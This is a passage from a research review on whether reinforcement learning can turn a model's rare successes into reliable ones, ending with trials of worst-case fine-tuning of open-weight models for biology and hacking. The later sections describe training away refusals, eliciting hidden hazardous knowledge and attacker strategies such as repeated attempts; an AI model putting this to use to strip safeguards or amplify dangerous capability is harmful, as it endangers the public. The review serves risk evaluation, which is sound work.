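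Yang also trained an 8-billion-parameter model to see how far the benefit of rewarding a success spreads to other problems. Repeated training on 60 hard physics problems raised the success rate on those problems from 10% to 28% but had no effect on 293 other hard problems or on a separate test set. A run of ordinary outcome-reward RL raised the test score from 16% to 26%, but this was because the model finished more of its answers, while its accuracy on finished answers stayed flat.

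Another test paired each hard training problem with an easier "twin" that required the same physics in a different setting. Scores rose about 10 points more on twins of problems that had earned a reward than on other twins, but the difference was no longer statistically clear after Yang adjusted for initial differences between the problems. The runs lasted at most 60 updates, so longer training might spread the benefit further. On this evidence, rewarding a few rare successes makes those problems easier but may do little for others.

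### Evidence of expansion in agents

Agents might gain more from RL than models that answer in one go, because each action can build on the result of the last. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question about the nationality of a film's director, which the agent can search for only after finding the director's name. The paper uses a measure called PASS@(k,T), the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds when each allows at most T rounds of interaction with the environment.

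Researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 200 questions that require searching a small set of documents. They then gave the original and trained models 64 attempts at each of 300 test problems, with up to five rounds of search where search was available.

| Type of problem (100 of each) | Solved by original model | Solved by trained model | Newly solved | No longer solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
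| Mathematics, no search | 84 | 84 | 3 | 3 |
| Two independent searches | 82 | 86 | 5 | 1 |
| Second search depends on the first | 77 | 81 | 5 | 1 |

On the questions with dependent searches, the trained model scored slightly lower than the original model with one attempt (33.5% against 36.3%) but scored higher as the number of attempts increased. This is the reverse of the crossover that Yue and colleagues found, and Zhai and colleagues take it as proof that RL expanded what the agent could do.

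The counts are too small to support such a firm conclusion. Only six of the 100 dependent-search questions were solved by one model and not the other, and a split at least as uneven as five to one would happen by chance 22% of the time. Combining the two kinds of search question gives a split of ten to two, and one at least that uneven would happen by chance about 4% of the time. The newly solved questions may also have been solvable before training, since 64 failures can't rule out a low success rate. Zhai and colleagues explain the gain as a shift towards strategies that the original model already used occasionally, which is amplification by the definitions used here.

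*KARL* (2026), from the software company Databricks, provides evidence from longer tasks. The researchers trained GLM 4.5 Air, an open-weight model, to answer questions by searching large document collections. They trained one version for three rounds on writing reports from biomedical papers, and its score rose from 66 to 85 with no sign of levelling off. Its average score on one attempt matched the original model's best of eight, and its best of two beat the original's best of 16. The researchers conclude that RL did more than sharpen the model. But an eightfold increase in how often the model produces a good report would give much the same pattern, even if the original model could already produce every one of those reports.

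They also tracked individual questions for another version of the model, which learned to identify a person or thing from several clues. They sorted the training questions by how many of 16 attempts succeeded before and after a round of RL:

- Of the questions that the original model never solved, 37.2% became partly solved.
- Of those it had partly solved, 33.3% became fully solved, meaning that all 16 attempts succeeded.
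- Of those it had fully solved, 6.4% became partly solved and none became unsolved.

Some of this movement is probably due to chance, since a model can easily fail 16 times on a question it sometimes solves. But chance would also have moved questions in the other direction, and very few fully solved questions got worse, so most of the improvement is probably real.

More importantly, the model in *KARL* never trained on the unsolved questions, because the researchers had removed all questions that the original model solved either every time or never. Training on questions it sometimes solved therefore helped it with questions it had never solved, whereas in Yang's experiment the model improved only on the problems it had practised. The likely reason is that the search questions have more in common than a varied set of physics problems. Qu's string problems, where rare successes led to a large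 gain, also shared the same few operations.

One result suggests that the search questions all required keeping track of information over a long task. When an agent's history grows too long, the agent has to summarize it before continuing. The original model scored 0.44 on a set of these questions, and the fully trained system scored 0.57. Using the trained model only to write the summaries raised the score to 0.54, while using it only to search raised it to 0.46. Much of the gain thus came from better summaries, which would help with almost any question of this kind. A model that fails at a long network attack because it loses track of its progress might improve in the same way.

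RL can also reduce an agent's coverage. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) reports that one model's pass@8 on 89 command-line tasks fell from 46.1% to 39.3% after 20 steps of RL. A version with extra training before RL did not show this drop. The difference was only six tasks and the run was very short, so this is weak evidence that agents narrow in the way Yue and colleagues describe.

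### Does the starting rate predict the gain?

Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025), in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, tested whether scores before RL predict scores after it. They fine-tuned many copies of two models in different ways, trained each copy with GRPO, and measured performance on seven mathematics benchmarks. The experiments used more than a million GPU hours. The table shows the rank correlation between each score before RL and pass@1 after RL. A correlation of 1 means both scores ranked the copies in the same order, and 0 means the rankings were unrelated.

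| What differed between copies | Model | Correlation using pass@1 before RL | Correlation using pass@64 before RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of fine-tuning | Llama-3-8B | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| Amount of fine-tuning | Mistral-NeMo-12B | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| Choice of examples | Llama-3-8B | 0.69 | 0.94 |
| Choice of examples | Mistral-NeMo-12B | 0.70 | 0.98 |

The share of problems a model could solve within 64 attempts therefore predicted its final success rate better than its single-attempt success rate did. This fits the view that outcome-reward RL turns occasional successes into regular ones. It also supports sampling a model many times before judging what training could achieve.

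However, these correlations concern the final score, not the gain. Because the final score is the starting score plus the gain, it can correlate closely with the starting score even if the gain is unpredictable. In some of Kang and colleagues' results, a higher starting score led to a smaller gain. Fine-tuning a model repeatedly on the same solutions raised its score before RL but left less room for improvement, and sometimes led to a worse final score. Copies of a third model, Qwen3-4B, started at very different levels and ended at about the same one.

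Bansal and colleagues also found that models with a higher pass@k before RL generally had a higher pass@k after it, but they show this in a plot rather than with a correlation coefficient. Two of their other findings are evidence against using the starting rate to forecast the gain. A model with four times as many parameters started higher but gained no more from RL than the smaller model. Adding mathematical text to the smaller model's pre-training led to substantially larger gains.

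Their lowest starting point most closely resembles a rare success. Early in pre-training, the model solved about 2% of school-level word problems, and RL raised this to about 18%. But the 18% comes only from runs that worked. Some repeat runs from early checkpoints, which differed only in their random seed, did not improve at all, so the starting rate can't determine the result.

Large gains from very low starting scores have occurred outside mathematics. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes training a model to write programs that a computer can prove correct. Its average reward on problems held out of training rose from 0.022 to 0.581. These figures aren't success rates, because the reward gave partial credit in stages, which may have helped the model get started. Later in training, its scores kept improving on the training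 problems but fell on the held-out ones.

None of these studies measures how much a 1% success rate on one particular task will rise with training, which is what an evaluator of dangerous capabilities most needs to know. They use averages over many problems, and Kang and colleagues compare versions of the same model. The studies' results justify using pass@k at large k to compare similar models that will go through similar training, but they don't provide a formula for converting a starting rate into a final one.

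### When sharpening is reassuring

Even if RL "only sharpens" a model and adds no new abilities, it could still turn occasional success at a dangerous task into reliable success. Sharpening could reduce the roughly 300 attempts needed at a 1% success rate to just a few, which matters most to an attacker who would be caught after the first failure. It makes little difference to the victim whether the model learned something new or became reliable at something it could already do. The attacker has no reason to care if the model gets worse at unrelated problems.

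The small size of the gains is a better reason for caution about the prediction. Across Yang's 20 pairs, the success rate on physics rose by less than 5 percentage points on average, and the AIME model improved only from 10% to 19%. These models were trained on broad sets of problems, mostly mathematics in Yang's case. Training on one narrow kind of task might produce much larger gains, as it did for Qu with string problems, but the comparisons of released models don't show that this usually happens.

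The sharpening results are somewhat reassuring about a model that never succeeds in many hundreds of attempts. Yang found very few problems that models could solve only after outcome-reward RL, and Yue and colleagues found that base models could match the trained ones given enough attempts. The results are less reassuring if the attempts were few or the token limit was tight. They are also less reassuring if a trainer can train the model on related tasks where it sometimes succeeds, as in *KARL*, or can obtain solutions from a stronger model. If RL narrows a model's coverage, testing only the trained version may miss rare successes that the base version would still produce. When both sets of weights are available, an evaluator needs to sample from both.

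## Experiments on tasks with no observed success

Outcome-reward RL needs some successful attempts to learn from. A model that never succeeded at a dangerous task in an evaluation might still be trainable this way, because it may make many more attempts during training or the trainer may have another way to produce a first success. Several groups have tried to train models on tasks where they had measured no success.

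### A graph search the model never solves

Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) studied such a task in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* The model receives a list of the connections in a star-shaped graph, whose branches run out from a central node. It must write the path from the centre to a named node at the end of one branch. In the hard version, the graph has ten branches of ten nodes each. A model that could follow a branch to its end would succeed about one time in ten by choosing a branch at random. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never succeeded, so it probably couldn't even follow a branch reliably.

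Plain outcome-reward RL left the success rate at zero, as expected. So did three methods that other researchers had developed for scarce rewards:

- **Better credit assignment.** VinePPO runs extra attempts from just before and just after each step, and rewards the step if it raises the success rate.
- **Dense rewards.** This method also scores each step, but by how much the step helps a second model, called the prover, to finish the task.
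- **Diversity incentives.** Best-of-N-aware fine-tuning rewards the model for getting at least one of N attempts right, which encourages varied attempts.

The first two methods score a step by whether later attempts succeed. If none succeed, every step scores zero, so the dense rewards provide no more signal than the final reward. A verifier that can check an unfinished answer would avoid this problem because it adds new information.

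Prakash and Buvanesh also tried provers that solved the hard graphs 65% and 85% of the time. With these provers, about half or more of the steps received a nonzero score, but the model still never succeeded, and its answers often degenerated into repeated characters. The researchers suspect that the provers worked too differently from the model being trained.

The model learned to solve the hard graphs, using the same plain RL algorithm that had failed before, when the training data included an equal number of smaller graphs with five branches of five nodes. Graphs easier than these didn't help. With two branches, the model learned to explore two and then commit to an answer, and with two-node branches, it learned to look the answer up in the list. Mixing all the sizes together also worked, so a trainer doesn't have to know in advance which size is right.

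One prover, trained only on the five-by-five graphs, solved 65% of the hard graphs. An evaluator who relied on the original model's success rate of zero would have missed how much training on a closely related task could achieve. However, this result comes from one small model on one artificial task.

### Hard mathematics problems

Easy problems had the opposite effect in a study of mathematics. Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026), in *POPE*, collected problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed in all 128 attempts of up to 32,000 tokens each. They first tried to make the model explore more. A bonus for less predictable text and a looser limit on updates towards rare successes both made the output increasingly random, and neither made many more problems solvable than plain RL did. Training for pass@k instead of pass@1 gave worse results, especially at larger k.

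They then compared training sets. All scores below are for the hard problems without hints. The easy problems were ones the model solved about 30% of the time.

| Training | pass@1 | pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6% | 7.4% |
| RL on 256 hard problems | 13.6% | 32.9% |
| RL on hard problems and 256 easy ones | 8.2% | 23.8% |
| RL on hard problems and 1,000 easy ones | 2.2% | 25.1% |
| RL on hard problems, with partial solutions | 15.5% | 42.5% |
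| RL on hard problems, with partial solutions, and 1,000 easy ones | 14.0% | 36.4% |
| Fine-tuning on complete human solutions | 2.0% | 12.4% |

The first two rows matter most for prediction because they show that 128 failures per problem do not rule out amplification. The researchers chose these problems because the model failed all 128 attempts at each, yet it solved them 0.6% of the time when tested again. A model with that success rate would fail 128 times in a row almost half the time. Plain RL then raised the rate to 13.6%, with no outside help except a verifier.

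Qu and colleagues took a human-written solution to each problem and found the shortest opening section from which the model could succeed at least once. They trained the model on each problem both with and without this opening as a hint. When the training set contained only hard problems, the hints added just 2 percentage points to pass@1 but almost 10 to pass@16. The hints raised pass@1 from 2.2% to 14.0% when the training set also contained 1,000 easy problems.

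The hints seem to help because the model restates and rethinks the steps it was given, and so learns to reach similar points without hints. When the researchers told it to continue without restating anything, it did better on problems with hints and worse on problems without them.

### Why easy problems helped in one study and hurt in the other

The graph-search model learned nothing without easier graphs, so adding them could hardly do harm. The mathematics model, however, was already learning from occasional successes on hard problems, and the easy problems competed with the hard ones. Qu and colleagues attribute this to "ray interference", the tendency of RL to keep improving on problems that already earn rewards, which hinders progress on the rest. Dilution may also have contributed, since hard problems made up only about a fifth of the largest mixture.

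The easy tasks also differed in how similar they were to the hard ones. Small and large graphs can be solved by the same procedure of following a branch, returning to the centre and trying the next, while two competition problems may have almost nothing in common. In a test with one hard problem and one easy one, Qu and colleagues found that the easy problem severely slowed learning on the hard one when the two were unrelated, but slowed it much less when they were closely related.

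This explanation fits both results, but neither study varied the starting rate and the similarity of the tasks together. It also fits the failure of training on very small graphs, which the model could solve without the procedure that large graphs require. It is therefore more informative to know whether a dangerous task has easier versions that require the same behaviour than to know whether the model can solve easy problems in the same field.

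### Learning to combine known functions

Shorter combinations of the same skills can serve as easier versions of a task. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 25 functions that alter a string, for example by removing its vowels. They gave the functions meaningless names, so the model had to remember what each one did. They then used outcome-reward RL to train it on combinations of two functions, and tested it on longer combinations of functions that it had not practised in RL.

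The success rate rose from about 5% to 30% on combinations of three functions and from 1% to 15% on combinations of four. RL on single functions left both rates near zero. Yuan and colleagues think the models in *OMEGA* mostly failed to combine their mathematical skills because they had practised each skill only on its own.

The training method also mattered. RL on two-function problems reached 64% on two functions and 27% on three. Self-training on successes, using the same problems, reached only 15% on two functions and at most 2.6% on three. A developer who tried only self-training would have concluded that the model could not learn the ability.

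On combinations of five functions, the trained model's lead over the original grew from 4 percentage points with one attempt to about 25 with roughly 1,000. On standard benchmarks, Yue and colleagues had seen such leads shrink and reverse as the number of attempts increased. Yuan and colleagues argue that RL had little room to improve the base models on those benchmarks, because they could already solve most of the problems given enough attempts.

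The model's mistakes suggest that it improved so broadly because RL corrected one habit that had hurt its performance on every combination. Before RL, more than half of its answers to three-function problems ignored the combination, for instance by applying only one function. After RL, this error disappeared, and most of the remaining failures were mistakes in applying an individual function.

The habit also carried over to Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. RL on strings raised the success rate on three-number puzzles from 17% to 35% in a model that had already learned the basics of Countdown. A model that hadn't learned them failed completely, as one would expect when a necessary skill is missing.

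The model already sometimes solved two-function problems when these experiments began. The researchers dropped any problem from a training step if all 16 attempts at it failed. As with the graphs, success on a shorter task made it possible to learn a longer one.

### Splitting the task into steps

A trainer who knows how to divide a task into steps can have the model write its own worked examples. In *Compositional Self-Improvement*, Shin, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked a model to carry out one step at a time and fed each result into the next. They joined the answers into 512 complete solutions, fine-tuned the model on them, and then ran outcome-reward RL. They didn't remove wrong solutions, and on the hardest task only 77% were right.

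Three of the tasks used a very small model and string functions from Yuan and colleagues. In the fourth, Qwen3.5-2B wrote Python programs that chain three functions. RL without the worked examples had twice the token budget.

| Task | Original model | Original model, given the steps | After RL alone | After worked examples and RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five string functions | 0% | 77.3% | 0% | 19.2% |
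| Four string functions | 0.2% | 85.4% | under 3% | 50.1% |
| Four string functions that keep the length the same | 0% | 90.0% | under 3% | 61.7% |
| Three Python functions | 3.3% | 92.2% | 54.3% | 55.6% |

RL alone worked well from a starting success rate of 3.3%, but achieved little from 0.2% and nothing on the five-function strings. In the last two cases, the low starting rate correctly predicted that plain RL would fail within the budget. It did not predict the results once the trainer supplied the steps, when two tasks with a measured rate of zero reached 19% and 62%.

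The original model's score when given the steps was a better guide, since the task with the lowest such score also had the lowest score after training. But four results are too few to establish a rule, and the scores with steps were all well above the scores after training. So someone who can divide the task into steps may not need to train the model at all.

The method depends on the model being reliable at each step. In a navigation task, Shin and colleagues compared starting models that crossed a single room 99% and 80% of the time. After training on chains of rooms, the models averaged success rates of 81% and 19%, respectively, on layouts of 2 to 13 rooms.

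It also depends on the task dividing cleanly into parts. *Learning to Reason with Curriculum II* (2026) analyses an algorithm that trains on short blocks of long tasks, so it doesn't need coverage of the full tasks. The analysis assumes that the same rule governs every step and that the verifier can check any block as a separate task. A network attack wouldn't meet the first condition because its stages require different skills.

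### Learning from failed attempts

Trainers can sometimes get a first success with much less help. In *MagicBeanStalk*, Lu, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model much larger than the others in these experiments, on 98 mathematics problems it had failed to solve in eight attempts each. They added one easier problem and its solution to each prompt, after checking that this didn't give away the answer to the original problem. The model then solved 78 of the 98 at least once, with an average success rate of 46.9%.

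Eight failures are weak evidence that the model can't solve a problem, but chance can't explain a rise to 47%. The model had the skills and needed a reminder of which ones to use. Writing the reminders required stronger models, which first solved the hard problems and then derived easier ones from them. Lu and colleagues used the same process to write new training problems, which raised the model's average score on eight mathematics benchmarks from 61.2 to 69.8.

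*LatentRevise* (Guo, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that requires only the correct final answer. The researchers take the first 80% of a failed attempt and adjust the numbers that represent its words inside the model, making the right answer more likely and the original wrong ending less likely. The model then writes a new ending, and the researchers keep the result if the answer is right. They constrain the adjusted numbers to stay close to those for real words, so that the adjustments can't simply encode the answer.

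They tried this on problems that the models had failed in all of 32 attempts, which made up 47% of the training set for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. About 40% of that model's failed problems yielded at least one correct solution. Training on the failed problems alone gave these results, averaged over four mathematics benchmarks:

| Training of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | pass@1 | pass@32 | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
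| None | 16.1% | 46.7% | – |
| RL, 8 attempts per problem | 14.7% | 44.8% | 5.8 |
| RL, 16 attempts per problem | 17.7% | 50.7% | 9.6 |
| RL with revised attempts | 18.1% | 53.5% | 7.2 |

Most of the gain in pass@1 came from doubling the number of attempts, which suggests that many of the problems counted as failed had a low but nonzero success rate. The verifier checked only the final answer, so some of the recovered solutions may contain unsound reasoning. The benchmarks also don't measure how often the trained model solves the problems it previously failed.

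### What the trainer has to supply

These methods all add information that the model's unaided attempts did not provide. They differ in what that information is and how hard it would be to obtain.

| Outside input | What the trainer needs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Easier versions | Tasks that the model sometimes solves and that call for the same behaviour | A model trained on small graphs solved 65% of large ones |
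| Partial solutions | The start of a correct solution, or a way to divide the task into steps | With the steps supplied for training, success on five-function strings rose from 0% to 19% |
| Demonstrations | Complete solutions in a form the model can learn from | Solutions from a stronger model helped with graph search |
| Intermediate checks | A verifier that can judge unfinished work | Clay and colleagues' model mastered a competition problem only with partial credit |

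Easier versions require the least knowledge of the hard task, because the trainer doesn't have to know how to solve it. The other inputs usually require a person or a stronger model that has solved the task or at least understands its structure.

Training on demonstrations doesn't always help. Prakash and Buvanesh report that fine-tuning on a stronger model's successful attempts was useful in graph search. In *POPE*, Qu and colleagues report that fine-tuning on human-written solutions left the model performing far worse than plain RL did, which they attribute to the difference between how people write solutions and how the model reasons. A trainer with access to a stronger model may therefore be better placed than one who has only human-written solutions.

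Intermediate checks need careful design, because a model can earn credit for later parts without solving the earlier ones. *From Reasoning Chains to Verifiable Subproblems* (2026) handles this by rewarding only an unbroken run of correct answers starting with the first part. A model that gets the first, second and fourth of four parts right earns credit for only the first two.

### What a zero predicts

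A trainer who has only the task and a verifier must wait for the model to succeed by itself. If an evaluator saw no successes, that is good evidence that the model won't succeed with little training, but only if the training run makes about as many attempts as the evaluator did. After 128 failures, the first success could still be about 40 attempts away on average. An RL run that makes eight attempts at each problem per pass will reach 128 attempts per problem after 16 passes, and a success on one problem may help with others. This is how training could amplify successes that evaluators had missed, both in *POPE* and in the Gemma model that learned to combine operations on five-digit strings.

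A success rate of zero is much weaker evidence about what a trainer could achieve by supplying easier versions of the task, partial solutions, demonstrations or intermediate checks. An evaluator can check for this by giving the model the steps or a worked example during the test, which takes far less effort than a training run. If the model then succeeds, the original zero is weak evidence that such training would fail. If it still fails, it may lack knowledge that the trainer would have to teach directly, a case that Qu and colleagues leave to future work.

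## Trials of further training in biology and cybersecurity

Most experiments on amplification use puzzles, mathematics or ordinary programming, where success does no harm. A few groups have tried to raise dangerous capabilities directly, mainly to decide whether a model's weights are safe to publish. OpenAI published the most detailed account of such a trial, which it ran on its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in 2025.

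### The gpt-oss trial

Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, wanted to know the most that a capable attacker could get out of gpt-oss after its release. They assumed an attacker who understands machine learning, has good RL software, can collect training data on the dangerous subject and has a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, but could not train a comparable model from scratch. The researchers took the attacker's role themselves, using the RL software that OpenAI uses to train its own reasoning models.

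The researchers made three new versions of gpt-oss. They trained one by rewarding it for complying with requests that gpt-oss had learned to refuse. Its refusals of unsafe requests fell to nearly zero, and it kept its scores on general benchmarks. They trained the other two to be as capable as possible, one in biology and one in cybersecurity.

They compared these versions with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below "High" in both fields. "High" is a level of capability at which OpenAI's safety framework requires stronger safeguards. In biology, it means a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

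### Biology scores and refusals

Training raised many of the biology scores, most of all on a set of long written questions about the stages of creating a biological threat. The released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the trained version scored above the expert baseline of about 20%. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to web browsing and to the model no longer refusing, although they think its ability also grew.

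A score of zero caused by refusals doesn't measure skill. Like the password-locked models, the released gpt-oss already had much of the ability, and training only had to make the model use it. Evaluators can avoid mistaking such a score for a lack of ability by testing a version that doesn't refuse.

Training helped less where the model lacked skill. The model was weakest at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. The researchers built extra practice material for this, but the trained model still fell short of the 54% that strong experts score. It beat o3 by one point on one of the four main biology tests and did worse on the other three. On four more tests, run with the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, it averaged about the same as o3. Taking the most common answer from several copies of the model brought no further gain, as one would expect if the copies tended to make the same mistakes.

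### Why hacking scores barely moved

The researchers trained the cybersecurity version on 264 capture-the-flag challenges from competitions, most at high-school or university level, and held back the professional-level challenges for the final test. On these, the trained version scored slightly higher than the original, but the difference was within the margin of error. The researchers also tested models on five simulated networks, or cyber ranges, four easy and one of medium difficulty. Neither o3 nor any version of gpt-oss completed any of them without hints.

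Wallace and colleagues point out that the two main sources of improvement in biology were missing here. The original model had never refused these challenges, so there were no refusals to remove, and browsing didn't help much. The trained version skipped browsing 74% of the time, and browsing turned up something useful only 4% of the time.

Most failures happened because the model wasted time on slow commands, struggled with its tools, used hints poorly or gave up too early on promising approaches, rather than because it lacked knowledge of hacking. Wallace and colleagues conclude that general agent skills were the bottleneck. OpenAI had already used extensive RL to improve those skills in gpt-oss, so the researchers were not surprised that a little more training on hacking challenges made no large difference.

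This explanation fits the earlier evidence. Qu's small models, which made large gains from rare successes, had received no RL on the string problems beforehand. The models Yang compared could already reason at length before RL, and they improved only modestly. A low success rate may be easier to raise with a little further training in a model that has had little RL than in one whose developer has already made the easy gains.

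However, the training set may have been part of the problem. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that it was fairly small and covered the necessary skills unevenly, with many cryptography challenges but no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. A similar lack of variety may help explain why training a model on about 280 software bugs failed. The final test also measured whether practice on easier challenges carried over to harder ones. An attacker with one target could instead train a model on many copies and variations of that target, and the trial doesn't show how well this would work.

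The researchers may also have missed some improvement because they calculated their margins of error from pass@12, the chance of solving a challenge at least once in 12 attempts. If training raised the success rate on a challenge from 30% to 90%, pass@12 would hardly change, because it would already have been about 99% before training. The trial is therefore better evidence that training made few new challenges solvable than that it failed to make occasional successes more reliable. A model with a 22% success rate on a cyber range would still fail all 12 attempts about 5% of the time.

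### How far more attempts would go

Wallace and colleagues also tried several other ways to raise the hacking scores. They fine-tuned gpt-oss on successful attempts by a stronger internal model, and they had gpt-oss propose several actions at each step and choose among them. None of these methods added more than four percentage points.

They then estimated what an attacker could achieve by simply trying again. They fitted the observed scores on professional challenges to the curve

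pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

where p is the success rate of one attempt and α allows for attempts that resemble one another. If α is 1, the attempts are independent and this is the usual formula. If α is 0.5, 100 attempts are worth only ten independent ones. From this curve, they estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set.

This extrapolation is rough, and Wallace and colleagues call it naive. The formula uses the same success rate for every challenge, but success rates on real tasks are rarely equal. If a quarter of the professional challenges were beyond the model's ability, it would never solve more than 75%, however many attempts it made. Still, a model that solves most challenges within a few hundred attempts is a plausible candidate for amplification, which makes the small effect of training on 264 related challenges more notable.

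Wallace and colleagues think that making so many attempts may be practical for a well-funded attacker who searches open-source code for flaws in private, but that needing so many would probably deter an attacker who has to stay hidden on a live system.

### Later trials

Other groups have since recommended this kind of trial. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) calls it a necessary step before releasing weights. But there is no agreed method, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says it is unclear how to rigorously estimate what a model could do after realistic tampering.

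Thinking Machines, an American AI company, tested its open-weight model Inkling before releasing it in July 2026. Inkling has 975 billion parameters, about eight times as many as gpt-oss-120b. The company's *Inkling Model Card* (2026) describes using versions with suppressed refusals to estimate the model's hidden abilities. According to the company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, these versions offered no new help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, compared with existing open-weight models.

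Thinking Machines calls this a study of worst-case capabilities, but it describes training the model only to comply, not to get better at dangerous tasks. Such a test can reveal skills that refusals had hidden, but not how far further training could raise a low success rate.

Removing refusals also matters less for models that seldom refuse. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, refused none of the hacking or biology tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI gave it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found that the model did refuse most requests with an openly malicious purpose, but never refused to develop exploits (programs that take advantage of a software flaw) when it worked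 as an agent. Refusals are therefore unlikely to explain a low score on that kind of task.

There is also evidence that hacking ability can rise considerably after release. *Feyospace-v1* (Li, W et al., 2026) reports that a team of seven raised the success rates of three open-weight models on a cybersecurity benchmark by an average of 24%. This counts against treating the gpt-oss result as a general limit on what further training can do. However, the models were not learning from their own successes, so the result doesn't show that a trainer could have achieved the same gain from those rare successes alone.

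Results in chemistry are similar. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (2026) reports that training open-weight models on their own outputs produced small or negative gains, while training them on a stronger model's outputs closed a substantial part of the gap with that model. In both fields, outside knowledge seems to have mattered more than a model's initial success rate.

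### Open-weight models a year later

The gpt-oss scores are now mainly of historical interest. In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI (2026) jointly tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on "The Last Ones", AISI's simulated 32-step network attack. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts and averaged 17 steps. GLM-5.2 averaged 11. The strongest American models averaged 28.5 steps, and the two that completed the attack most often did so in six and seven of ten attempts.

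Kimi K3 was still far behind the strongest models on the hardest part of exploit development. In a test based on 41 flaws in the software that runs web programs in the Chrome browser, it never ran code of its own choosing on the target. The strongest models did so for 20 flaws on average.

Other tests had similar results. CAISI measured success rates of 39% for GLM-5.2, 66% for Claude Mythos Preview and 71% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on 285 difficult capture-the-flag challenges. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that leading open-weight models trail the best closed ones by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. In November 2026, the *Beam Model Technical Report* described another model's hacking ability as "competent but clearly bounded", based on 50 capture-the-flag challenges. It added that better software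 for running the model as an agent would probably raise the scores.

The best open-weight models have caught up with the best closed ones on at least one type of defensive task, writing rules for detecting network intrusions. Garg, Gottumukkala and colleagues (2026) tested 26 models on this work in *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights*. The result depended partly on how many messages the models could use. Under the benchmark's standard limit, one open-weight model ran out of messages on 12 of 50 tasks and scored zero on all 12, even for stages it had already completed. With a higher limit, it finished every task.

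The progress on cyber ranges supports the view that weak general agent skills were limiting gpt-oss. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that Kimi K3 was much better than earlier open-weight models at keeping track of a long attack, interpreting the output of its tools and recovering from failed approaches. Wallace and colleagues saw weaknesses in similar areas in gpt-oss. But Kimi K3 differs from gpt-oss in many other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the cause. UK AISI likewise could not tell whether GLM-5.2 stalled partway through "The Last Ones" because it lacked hacking skill or because it couldn't sustain a long plan.

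Kimi K3 succeeded in one of ten attempts, which is the kind of low success rate this question is about. A model could not plausibly complete a whole attack by blind luck, so Kimi K3 almost certainly has the necessary skills. Its true success rate is much less certain, since one success in ten is compatible with anything from 0.3% to 45%. UK AISI and CAISI don't report any attempt to train the model further, so we can't tell from their work whether training on successes like this one would bring it up to the level of the best closed models.

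### Removing the knowledge before training

Amplification is hardest when the model lacks knowledge that the task requires. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) created such models by removing documents related to hazardous biology from the training data. Their strictest filter removed 8% to 9% of the documents. They then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens.

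The researchers then tested the models with questions on biology related to biological threats but not itself dangerous. When the models had to judge each answer separately, so that they couldn't guess by comparing the options, the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering did not reduce their performance in other subjects.

The researchers tested how easily the models could regain the missing knowledge by fine-tuning them on scientific text about those subjects. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 training steps on about 300 million tokens, whereas a few hundred steps are usually enough to undo safeguards that developers add after pre-training. One such safeguard quickly stopped working even when the researchers trained the model on unrelated encyclopedia articles, but training on those articles had no effect on the filtered models' knowledge of biology.

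This is strong evidence that missing knowledge is harder to restore than hidden knowledge, but the training was modest in absolute terms. Each run took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, far less computing than the attacker in the gpt-oss trial had available. O'Brien and colleagues accept that longer runs would cost little more. They think getting enough good text on a truly dangerous subject would be the bigger obstacle, since they used an existing collection of 24,453 documents that experts had assembled for research.

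The filtered models could also answer questions about the missing subjects when the prompt included a passage with the answer. Another safeguard made this harder, but none of the safeguards the researchers tried withstood further training combined with such passages. An attacker who already has the right documents may therefore not need to train the knowledge back into the model. The attacker could also read those documents without a model, so this weakness matters most if the model can do more with the information than the attacker can.

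The experiment does not show how well filtering works for larger models. The filtered models were small, had no training as assistants and answered only multiple-choice questions. Thinking Machines says a more capable model might work out the missing facts by general reasoning. Scale AI reports that fine-tuning and other methods can get past safeguards and bring out dangerous knowledge in specialised models that work with biological data instead of ordinary language.

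OpenAI's experience suggests that filtering must also be thorough. The company filtered hazardous material from the training data of gpt-oss and cut several biology datasets by about half. But gpt-oss still did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability trained without these cuts. A model can probably learn most facts from the remaining half of the documents. Filtering may also work less well against hacking, which relies heavily on ordinary programming skills that developers want their models to have.

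### Flags, graders and laboratory results

Besides the knowledge their tasks require, hacking and biology differ in how easily a trainer can tell whether an attempt succeeded. In hacking, a program can check a captured flag almost instantly, so nearly all of the cost comes from running the attempt. UK AISI estimates that a full-length run on a cyber range costs $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a weaker open-weight model.

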